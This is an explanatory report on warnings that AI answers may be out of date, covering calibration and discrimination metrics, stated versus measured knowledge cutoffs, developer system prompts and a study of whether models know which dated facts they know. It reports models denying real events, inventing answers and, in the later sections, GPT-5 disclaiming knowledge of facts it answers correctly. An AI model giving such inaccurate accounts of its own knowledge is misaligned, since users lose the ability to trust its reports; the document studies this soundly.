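# Warnings That an AI Answer May Be Out of Date: Their Accuracy and How Users Read Them

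## What a warning about an outdated answer claims, and how to score it

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text, which ends at some date. Assistants built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, therefore answer questions about the present partly from text written before that date, and they often warn that an answer may be out of date. A *staleness flag* is any such warning, whether the model produces it or the interface displays it.

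A warning that an answer may be out of date makes a claim that can be true or false. The claim can also be true but useless, which is harder to notice. Weather forecasters have long known this problem. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning will be right on average, but the forecast won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### Why a trained model's answers age

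*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) says that a model's internal knowledge never updates after training, and that when asked about later times, the model tends either to fabricate facts or to give answers that used to be correct. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a method for finding when a model's training data ends, adds that major updates are rare, so a released model keeps the same facts until its successor is released.

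The *stated cutoff* is the date that a developer or a model gives as the end of the training data. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), developers publish it to tell users after what date the outputs can be unreliable. The *effective cutoff* is the date when a model's knowledge of a given subject or source ends, as measured by tests. The two dates can differ by some months.

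How much this matters depends on the question. A model's answer about the boiling point of water won't go out of date. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at the other extreme, asking how many goals Messi has scored this year. The correct number rises through the season, but a model without fresh sources keeps giving the same one.

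Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, turn the idea into a definition. Write a(f, t) for the true answer to a question about fact f at time t. For a model whose training data end at time c, the fact has *drifted* if

a(f, c) ≠ a(f, now).

Whether a fact has drifted in this sense depends on the model as well as the fact. Pennsylvania got a new governor in January 2023, so its governor's identity has drifted for a model whose training data end in 2022, but not for one whose data end in 2024.

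An answer can rely on an outdated fact without containing a statement that anyone would recognise as dated. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of health advice, where a model can base a recommendation on recently outdated medical knowledge and the recommendation may contain no name or year that reveals the problem.

### Stale answers, unseen events and inventions

Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat about officeholders and football coaches. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a small chat model from Meta whose training data end in September 2022. When asked for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered "Wolf." Tom Wolf had held the office until Josh Shapiro succeeded him. This is *stale recall*, an answer that was true when the training data were current but that later events have made outdated.

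Some stale answers are older than the cutoff would suggest. When asked for the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same model named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique, although Tuchel had left the club in 2020, well within the period the training data cover. Elbadry and colleagues class the Wolf and Tuchel answers separately, but in both cases the user sees a name that was once right. A warning such as "this may have changed since September 2022" would be true of the Tuchel answer but would understate its age.

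An event after the end of the training data causes a different failure, because the model has no old answer to give. On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and its reply included "That didn't happen." That version's knowledge cutoff was September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got the correct answer, because this time the assistant searched the web. Search can fix this failure, but only if the software that controls searching triggers one, and companies do not disclose how that software works.

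*Wired* also tried Perplexity, an AI search service. Perplexity denied the capture, stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and attributed any sensational claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. CJR acknowledges that the dated clause made the answer technically accurate. The clause is a kind of warning that the answer may be out of date, but the surrounding text discourages readers from heeding it.

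The remaining failure is *confabulation*, an answer that was never true. Llama-2-7B-Chat named Bilić as the 2026 coach of NK Lokomotiva, a Croatian football club. The coach was Jelavić, and the record of coaches that Elbadry and colleagues compiled lists no Bilić at any date. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) makes the same distinction between content that was once correct and content that no available source can verify, such as a reading list of books that do not exist.

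Users can't tell an outdated answer from an invented one by looking at it, but a warning about dates is appropriate only for the outdated one. A user who reads "this may have changed since 2022" next to Bilić's name will conclude that Bilić used to have the job, even if the model invented the answer.

### A notice on everything, or a flag on this answer

A *generic disclaimer* is a notice that appears in the same words on every answer, such as "My information may be out of date." It appears whether the question is about the capital of France or the current mayor of a small town. An *answer-specific flag* is a warning that an assistant gives only on some answers, based on an estimate of their reliability. An example is "This office may have changed hands since 2024."

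Whether an assistant ever withholds a warning matters more than how the warning is worded. A warning that appears only beside risky answers is an answer-specific flag, even if its wording is vague. If it appears beside every answer, it is a generic disclaimer, however precise it sounds. When warnings are answer-specific, a missing warning is also informative. For example, if the assistant usually adds a warning when it names the current holder of an office but omits it for one answer, a user can reasonably take the omission as a sign that the answer is current.

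Many answers also contain *hedges*, words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". A hedge is a staleness flag only if it means that the answer may be out of date. "Probably Wolf" could mean that someone else may now hold the office, or that the model's sources conflicted.

A generic disclaimer is almost impossible to refute, since it stays true as long as any answer might be old. A flag on a specific answer can be wrong, either by appearing on a current answer or by failing to appear on an outdated one, and evaluators can count both kinds of error.

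### Scoring the warnings on a hundred answers

Consider a hypothetical assistant that answers 100 questions. Twenty answers are outdated and 80 are current; leave confabulation aside. One version of the assistant puts the notice "20% likely to be outdated" on all 100 answers. Another version flags 22 answers: 14 of the 20 outdated ones and, wrongly, 8 of the 80 current ones.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, write the condition for a model's confidence in its own answers:

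P(answer is correct | stated probability = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Answers given 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Likewise, answers given a 20% chance of being outdated should be outdated 20% of the time. The notice meets this condition exactly, since the only probability it states is 20% and 20 answers in 100 are outdated. Its *expected calibration error*, the usual summary figure, is therefore zero. This figure is the average gap between stated and observed rates when answers are grouped by stated probability, with each group weighted by its size.

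But the notice does not distinguish one answer from another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) illustrates this with a model that always states 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, because calibration is a property of the whole batch, but nobody can tell from its stated confidence which answers are right. The same paper also counts a model that hedges on every response as a calibration failure, though by the paper's own definition it isn't necessarily one. If the constant hedge matches the average error rate, the model is calibrated but lacks *discrimination*, which is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones or, for these warnings, current answers from outdated ones.

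The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For staleness flags, the bet is that a randomly drawn outdated answer carries a stronger warning than a randomly drawn current one.

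With the notice, every draw is a tie, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5. The flag's AUROC comes from the 20 × 80 = 1,600 possible pairs of one outdated and one current answer. In 14 × 72 = 1,008 of them, only the outdated answer has a flag, so the bet wins. In 544 pairs, both answers have a flag or neither does, and these ties count as 272 wins. In the other 48, only the current answer has a flag, so the bet loses. The AUROC is (1,008 + 272) / 1,600 = 0.8.

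Of the 22 flagged answers, 14 (64%) are outdated, compared with 6 of the 78 unflagged ones (8%). If the assistant printed those rates beside its answers, the warnings would be as well calibrated as the notice and far more informative.

The *Brier score* takes account of both properties at once. It is the mean squared error of a probability:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²,

where p is the stated chance that an answer is outdated, and y is 1 if it is outdated and 0 if not. Lower is better. Under the notice, each of the 20 outdated answers contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each of the 80 current ones contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The total is 16, and the score 0.16. With 64% on the flagged answers and 8% on the rest, the score falls to 0.106.

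A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, sets out, accounts for the difference:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of outdated answers. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and no warning can change it. Resolution is the spread of the actual rates around q. For the flag, it is 0.22 × (0.64 − 0.20)² + 0.78 × (0.08 − 0.20)², or about 0.054. Miscalibration is zero for the notice and for the flag with accurate numbers, so the notice scores 0.16 and the flag scores 0.16 − 0.054 = 0.106. Foulley remarks that the only calibrated forecast with no discrimination is one that always states the average. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats that forecast's score as the benchmark that any useful forecast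 has to beat.

A flag that discriminates well can still fail to beat it if the flag's percentages are wrong. The table adds two more versions of the flag, which mark the same 22 answers. One gives exaggerated percentages. The other gives none, so a literal-minded user reads the flag as "certainly outdated" and its absence as "certainly current".

| Warning | Stated chance of being outdated | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
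|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on all 100 answers | 20% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Flag with accurate numbers | 64% on 22 answers, 8% on 78 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.106 |
| Flag with exaggerated numbers | 95% on 22 answers, 30% on 78 | No | 0.8 | 0.167 |
| Flag read as a verdict | 100% on 22 answers, 0% on 78 | No | 0.8 | 0.140 |

The AUROC is the same for every version of the flag because it depends only on the ranking. Researchers disagree about whether this is an advantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it does not test whether the numbers themselves are meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale, and a measure that ignores scale can still show whether that confidence separates correct answers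 from incorrect ones. For staleness flags, the better measure probably depends on what the user is deciding. Someone choosing which of several answers to check needs the ranking, while someone deciding whether one answer is safe enough to act on needs a meaningful number.

The percentage printed on a warning can also be wrong when the warning is used on a different set of questions. Suppose the same flag is used on questions about slower-moving facts, where only 10 answers in 100 are outdated, and it still catches 70% of outdated answers and wrongly marks 10% of current ones. It then flags 7 outdated answers and 9 current ones, so 44% of flagged answers are outdated instead of 64%. The AUROC is still 0.8, but the printed "64%" is wrong, and so is the "20%" on the generic notice.

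Users need to know which answers to look up. A user who checks the 22 flagged answers finds 14 of the 20 outdated ones. A user who has only a generic disclaimer and picks answers at random has to check 70, on average, to find as many. The disclaimer can be accurate to the percentage point and still not help the user choose which answers to check.

Assuming that readers pick at random slightly understates the notice's value. Most people know that governors change and that capital cities mostly do not, and a general reminder might be enough to make them apply that knowledge. In that case, it is the reader who identifies which answers are likely to be outdated. Readers will do this worst on subjects they know little about, which is where they rely on an assistant most.

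### Believing a source and acting on an answer

A warning has an effect only through what people do after reading it, so describing that effect requires separate terms. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, distinguish *trust*, an attitude towards a system, from *reliance*, the observable behaviour of acting on its answers. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also describes overreliance as an action rather than a feeling, and adds that people typically do not intend it.

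Across the hundred answers, a user who ignores the notice and accepts everything overrelies 20 times, and one who rejects everything because of the notice underrelies 80 times. A user who rejects only the flagged answers overrelies 6 times and underrelies 8 times. Looking an answer up before acting on it avoids both mistakes but takes time.

Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires users to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on that distinction. A warning can help users make the distinction without getting them to act on it. Users' attitudes are a poor measure of either, because a person may thoroughly distrust an assistant and still use an outdated answer when there is no time to find a better one.

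## What assistants say about their cutoff date, and where their knowledge ends

Much of what an assistant tells users about the age of its knowledge comes from instructions written by its developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, begins every conversation in its apps with a *system prompt*, text that the model receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of this text, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search, and its updates to the prompt do not apply to software that calls Claude directly. The published wording therefore covers the situation where a warning about outdated information matters most, because an assistant that can't search can't find out what has changed.

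### What developers tell assistants to say

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the prompt dated 9 November 2026, which gives the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the end of May 2026. Under this prompt, Claude should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone today. On current matters, such as who holds an office, it should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant and keep caveats brief.

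Claude's prompt includes an instruction to neither confirm nor deny events a user mentions that may have happened after May. An assistant that followed this rule would not have answered "That didn't happen" when *Wired* asked about the capture of Maduro. The prompt makes one exception. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude's training data end before these events, so the prompt includes a description of them, an instruction to confirm them, and a warning that this information may itself be out of date.

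Anthropic used longer wording earlier in the year. Its *System Prompts* gives a cutoff of early August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a prompt from February 2026, and of late January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, in a prompt from April. Sonnet's knowledge was already six months old on the date of its prompt. In both prompts, Anthropic told Claude to say so whenever it was not "absolutely certain" that a recalled fact was true and pertinent. The November text drops "absolutely", so fewer answers need a caveat if the model takes the instruction literally.

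OpenAI's public instructions are more general. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. The 27 October edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists "expressing uncertainty" as one of several ways to limit the damage from mistakes, along with avoiding factual errors, controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. That passage covers errors of every kind, not only those caused by outdated knowledge. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of an earlier edition with their ranks. In that edition, "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the easiest kind of rule to override, while the rule against factual errors ranks higher.

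Models do not always follow such instructions. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of its tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These overall rates don't measure how often a model expresses uncertainty when it should.

### Which instructions produce a flag

If a user asks Claude for the governors of all fifty US states, the rule on officeholders calls for the same note on every name, or one note for the whole list. The rule produces answer-specific flags across a mixed set of questions, because it flags governors but not capital cities. Within the list, however, the note works like a generic disclaimer, because the user still can't tell which governors have left office.

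Another sentence in the November prompt is broader still, telling Claude to give a warning wherever its knowledge "could be superseded". That covers almost all knowledge outside mathematics and settled history, so a model that took the sentence literally would attach a warning to nearly everything. The instruction to mention the cutoff only when relevant would reduce the number of warnings. How many users see depends on how the model balances the two instructions, which the prompt doesn't specify.

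The rule about certainty is the most likely to produce a warning on a particular answer. Under it, Claude should say so when it is unsure whether something it recalls is true, and suggest a search. OpenAI's instruction to express uncertainty works the same way. Both depend on the model being less certain about facts that have changed, and an instruction cannot create that difference in certainty. A model could also satisfy either company's wording by hedging every response, since neither company asks for a probability that anyone could check.

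The remaining rules depend on the cutoff date. Claude has to compare an event with May 2026 to decide whether it "may post-date the cutoff", and a user who hears that date will make the same comparison. If Claude's knowledge of some subject ends earlier, both will rely on answers they should check.

### Dating a model by the text it predicts best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to measure it. The paper opens with the example of a person who relies on a model for tax advice. The developer advertises a 2023 cutoff, but the model's version of the tax code dates from 2022.

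The method exploits the fact that a language model predicts text better when it has seen that text, or something close to it, during training. For Wikipedia it works like this:

1. Collect dated versions of the same documents. The researchers took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure how well the model predicts each version. They used the first 512 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.
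3. Average the results for each month, after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%, and rescale them so that the best month gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
4. Take the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The measure in the second step is *perplexity*. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gave every token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Lower values mean that the text was easier to predict. The lowest point is sometimes a broad dip instead of a sharp one, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a spread of dates.

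The researchers varied the method for news articles, because an article is published once and rarely changes. They collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and looked for the point where perplexity starts to rise.

Some models' measured cutoffs matched the dates of their training data. GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia were all trained on the Pile, an open dataset that contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. All three predicted the March 2020 versions of Wikipedia articles best. Their perplexity rose on news from early 2020, when the Pile's web data end.

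RedPajama did much worse. Its training data include a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet it best predicted the versions from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but other websites had copied the pages. The model still predicted Wikipedia text well, and it predicted the versions from around January 2020 best.

### How old text outweighs new text

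To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for passages that closely matched a Wikipedia page and assigned each to the month whose version of the page it resembled most. This is possible only when a developer publishes the data. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), by Ai2, the institute that makes the open model Olmo, quotes Marone as saying that the team also tried the method on closed models but couldn't verify the results.

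Part of the explanation is that most of the models learned from Common Crawl, an archive made by repeatedly copying large parts of the web. Each crawl is dated by when the pages were copied, but many of the pages are much older. A 2023 crawl contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents predate 2023, even though the developers had added a fresh copy of the whole encyclopedia.

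Imperfect removal of duplicates makes the imbalance worse. Developers use software to delete repeated text, but it misses copies that differ slightly, for example in spacing or citation numbers. Several copies of an old page can therefore survive, while the newest version typically appears once.

The Pile shows how to prevent this. Its creators deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. Cheng and colleagues compared the ordinary Pythia with a version trained on deduplicated data, which lacked the extra copies. In the deduplicated version, the sharp dip at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many copies of each version of a document the training data contains, and adding one recent document does little to change it.

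This could also help explain answers that are older than the cutoff should allow, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat's naming of Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain. The model may have given the old answer because pages that name Tuchel greatly outnumbered later ones. Nobody has checked this for that answer, and Meta has not released the data needed to do so.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts wording, though, and most edits to an encyclopedia page don't change the facts. A model that best predicts the 2019 version of a page might still name the current mayor correctly. The models in the study are also several generations old, and newer models from the same developers may mix data differently. *Dated Data* is best read as the origin of the idea and the clearest account of its causes, but it doesn't provide figures for today's assistants.

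### Dating a model by the news it knows

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. *LLMLagBench*, from the University of Lodz, needs only the model's answers. Its creators gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. A typical question asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They threw out questions that a model could answer without the news, such as when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021.

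Each model under test is instructed to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The next step is to find where the grades fall. With the questions in date order, an algorithm called PELT divides the timeline into segments and chooses the division with the lowest total cost. For shifts in an average, the cost usually has this form:

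cost = Σ (grade − average grade of its segment)² + β × (number of breaks).

An extra break always improves the fit, so the penalty β makes the algorithm add one only when the improvement is large. The algorithm doesn't require the number of breaks in advance.

The benchmark covers 35 models, and developers had declared a cutoff for 23 of them. For 14 of those 23, the last measured break is at least three months from the declared date, and in 13 of the 14 it is earlier. (One model had two declared dates, and this count uses the nearer.) The table shows a selection of models, with the cutoff each gave when asked.

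| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks | Refusals after the last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 96% |
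| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

The models' own answers are less accurate than the developers' dates. Of the 23 models, 17 gave an earlier cutoff than their developer did and none gave a later one. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was almost three years earlier than OpenAI's date and two years earlier than the measured one. *LLMLagBench* suggests that developers may have trained models to answer cautiously, or that models are bad at judging how far their training data extends. Either explanation is a good reason to put the date in the system prompt, as Anthropic does.

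A model that gives an early cutoff date is not necessarily cautious about later events. GPT-OSS-120B gave the earliest cutoff in the table, yet it declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured break and got most of the rest wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. These refusals are a kind of warning, but the test encourages them by offering "I don't know" as an answer, which ordinary conversations don't do. The questions also concern events that aren't in the model's training data. A model that reliably declines them could still give outdated answers to other questions, such as naming a former governor as the current one.

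A related weakness is that the automated grader, like a person, can mistake an outdated answer for a correct one. Asked when George Foreman died (March 2025), a model might reply that he is still alive, and *LLMLagBench* acknowledges that its grader could give that answer high marks because it is plausible. In a check on one model, 20 of 252 answers about events after its cutoff received full marks through lucky guesses or grader mistakes, which is too few to hide a large drop in scores.

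### Models with more than one break

Grok 4's average grade stays at about 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024, then falls. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its refusal rate rises from 29% to 47% and then to 95% over the same periods. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 closely matches the second drop, but users can't tell from it that the model knows less about the two years before.

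*LLMLagBench* calls the earlier breaks partial cutoffs and suggests that they come from different stages of training. A developer might train a model on a huge collection of text that ends in early 2023 and later add a smaller amount of newer text. The model would then have some knowledge of 2024, but less than it has of 2022.

That is plausible for any one model, but eleven models from nine developers have their first break at either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished their main data collection within about a week of each other. The pattern could come from a shared source of web text that thinned out after late February 2023, or from a change in the benchmark's questions. Harder questions from March 2023 onwards would lower the grades of models with patchy knowledge but not those of the strongest models. This would explain why Grok 4, which has the highest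 average grade, shows no break there. The final breaks are better evidence of where a model's knowledge ends, because they differ between models and often lie near the declared cutoff dates.

### Why one date cannot cover every subject

The two methods can assign very different dates to the same model without either being wrong. *LLMLagBench* finds the last point at which a model's knowledge still covers much of the news, while *Dated Data* finds the version of a document that most influenced the model. A model could answer questions about an election in early 2023 and still describe most towns, companies and regulations as they were in 2019. When a fact has changed, the training data may contain both versions, and it matters to the user which one the model repeats.

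Even a perfect measurement of a model's cutoff would apply only to the kind of material used in the test. *LLMLagBench* drew its questions from eleven British and American news outlets, and *Dated Data* used heavily edited Wikipedia pages and one newspaper. Neither can show when a model's knowledge of Polish tax law or a small town's bus timetable ends. A test that used another kind of dated fact found a gap of seven quarters for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with three months in *LLMLagBench*. An accurate description of a model's knowledge would treat each subject separately, and would often have to describe a gradual decline instead of giving a date.

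A warning that relies on one date can therefore be missing when it is needed or appear when it isn't. Suppose an assistant has a stated cutoff of May 2026, but its knowledge of tax rules effectively ends in 2024. If a rate changed in 2025, the assistant will give the old rate without a warning, because the change happened before the stated cutoff. Adding "as of May 2026" would make things worse by implying that the model's knowledge covers two more years than it does. If the stated date is too early, as with GPT-OSS-120B's September 2021, the assistant will warn about things it knows. Ai2 points out that people in fields such as medicine often treat the cutoff as a safeguard, and that measuring the gap between stated and effective cutoffs would let developers flag the questions most at risk of outdated answers.

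A more accurate cutoff date would not prevent every failure. *LLMLagBench* asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that level its legal limit in February 2024. The model relied on older American standards with higher thresholds and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The example is a little less clear than the paper suggests, because a European limit does not replace an American one, so the answer was outdated only for workers in Europe. But a caveat was appropriate in either case, and the developer's cutoff of December 2023 was early enough to justify one. The question did not mention a date, an officeholder or recent events, so a rule that looks for those things would have missed it.

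## Whether models know which dated facts they know

Telling a model to warn when it is unsure works only if the model can distinguish the facts it knows from those it doesn't. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by building FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from January 1999 to September 2026, and comparing models' answers with what the models claimed to know.

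They built it for finance, where analysts often test a model's forecasting with a *backtest*: they ask it to predict past months and check the predictions against what happened. If the model has memorized an outcome but responds "I don't know" when asked about it, analysts can mistake its recall for a forecast. For an ordinary user who only wants the figure, the same false denial is a needless warning.

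### One inflation figure, four prompts

One of the facts is the US headline inflation rate for June 2023, which was 3.0%. In the first prompt, the model chooses between 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. All four prompts tell the model to rely on its own knowledge, without searching, and to reply with a single letter.

The second prompt lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, which makes eight options. A model that picks 3.0% as a guess has given the right answer but disclaimed knowledge of it. The third prompt has the same pairs but asks for a prediction of June 2023 inflation, so one option in each pair claims to know the outcome already and the other predicts it. The fourth repeats the third and adds "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date."

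The facts are monthly values of twelve economic series, such as unemployment and oil prices; month-end share prices of 50 large companies; and the Federal Reserve's decisions to raise, lower or keep its interest rate. The researchers scored every answer against the first published figure, ignoring later revisions. To test how reliable a model's claims are, they grouped the facts by the model's choice in the second prompt, then checked its answers to the first prompt.

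### Why a guesser scores about 27%

Many economic figures change little from month to month, so a model can often find the right option by choosing the one nearest to the previous month's value. Qian and colleagues excluded the 47% of numerical facts where this works from the accuracy score. They kept the June 2023 inflation figure because the option nearest to May's 4.0% is 3.4%, which is wrong.

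The Federal Reserve's decisions have a different shortcut. The rate stayed unchanged in 78% of months, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would look well informed. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months and averaged the three, which gives that model one third. With 1,007 four-option questions and 333 three-option ones left, the score for random guessing is

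(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

These controls remove only the simplest shortcuts. A model that has learned that inflation was falling in the spring of 2023 can favour the lower options without having learned the June figure. This may be why accuracy often stays a little above 27% even on questions about months after a model's knowledge ends.

### What six models answered and claimed

The table gives the results for four leading models and two small ones. The accuracy figures cover the 1,340 controlled facts, while the share of claims covers all 2,226.

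| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right on claimed facts | Right on disclaimed facts | Gap within periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | 39 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | 28 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | 6 points |

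Qian and colleagues conclude that most leading models know more than they claim, and they illustrate it with GPT-5's 76% and 38%. That comparison overstates the difference. The two percentages cover different sets of facts, and on the 1,340 controlled facts GPT-5 claims to know about 45%. The 76% also includes lucky guesses. If a model either knows a value or guesses at random, the share k that it knows follows from

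accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.27,

which gives 67% for GPT-5. The formula is rough, because a model can half-know a figure, but it puts knowledge and claims on a similar footing.

By this measure, GPT-5 still claims to know far fewer of the controlled facts than it does, 45% against 67%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claim about as much as they know. GPT-4o knows about 31% and claims 29%, and DeepSeek knows 37% and claims 36%. Llama-3.3-70B claims far more than it knows, 52% against about 22%.

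DeepSeek claims to know roughly as many facts as it gets right, but they are often not the same facts. It gets 65% of the claimed facts right and 48% of the disclaimed ones, so its disclaimers do little to help a reader choose which answers to check. Similarly, the generic notice in the hundred-answer example had the correct overall rate but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The last column of the table removes the effect of dates by comparing claimed and disclaimed facts from the same period, using five-year blocks before 2021 and half-years afterwards. Without this step, any model that disclaims recent facts and gets them wrong would show a gap in accuracy between claimed and disclaimed facts, even if its claims about older facts were random. GPT-5's gap shrinks from 34 points to 18, which means that much of the original gap came from the dates of the facts.

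### GPT-5's disclaimers before and after its knowledge ends

Qian and colleagues place the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020. They place the end of its claimed knowledge at the last quarter for which it claims knowledge at least half as often as it does for 2015 to 2020.

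| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Disclaimed before the end | Right on those | Disclaimed after the end | Right on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

GPT-5's 61% on disclaimed facts is an average of two very different groups. Of the 1,109 controlled facts inside its knowledge window, it disclaims about 510 and gets 75% of them right. It disclaims all 231 facts after the window and gets 33% of those right. Together they give

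(510 × 0.75 + 231 × 0.33) / 741 ≈ 0.62,

which matches the published 61% apart from rounding.

GPT-5's disclaimer, "I do not know this value," works very well as a warning about dates. The model stops claiming knowledge in the quarter when its knowledge ends, which is also the quarter of OpenAI's stated cutoff, September 2024. For earlier facts the disclaimer is a poor warning, since 75% of disclaimed answers are right. That share falls to 33% for later facts, so a reader who doesn't know when GPT-5's knowledge ends can't tell how likely a disclaimed guess is to be right. Readers learn much more when the disclaimer is missing, because GPT-5 is right on 95% of the facts it claims to know.

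Many of the needless disclaimers concern share prices. GPT-5 picks the right price 59% of the time but claims to know it only 5% of the time. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then guessed $55.51, which was correct. On Federal Reserve decisions, how often the models claim to know the answer is much closer to how often they get it right.

Calling all of these disclaimers false would be unfair. The model can only choose between saying it knows and saying it does not, and a careful person who was 75% sure of a share price might also choose "I do not know". Picking a price from a list is also easier than recalling it. GPT-5 may therefore be applying a strict standard to the word "know", which would fit its 95% accuracy on the facts it claims to know. The disclaimer is still too coarse to be a useful warning, because the model uses the same words for a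 fairly reliable memory and for a figure published after its training data ends.

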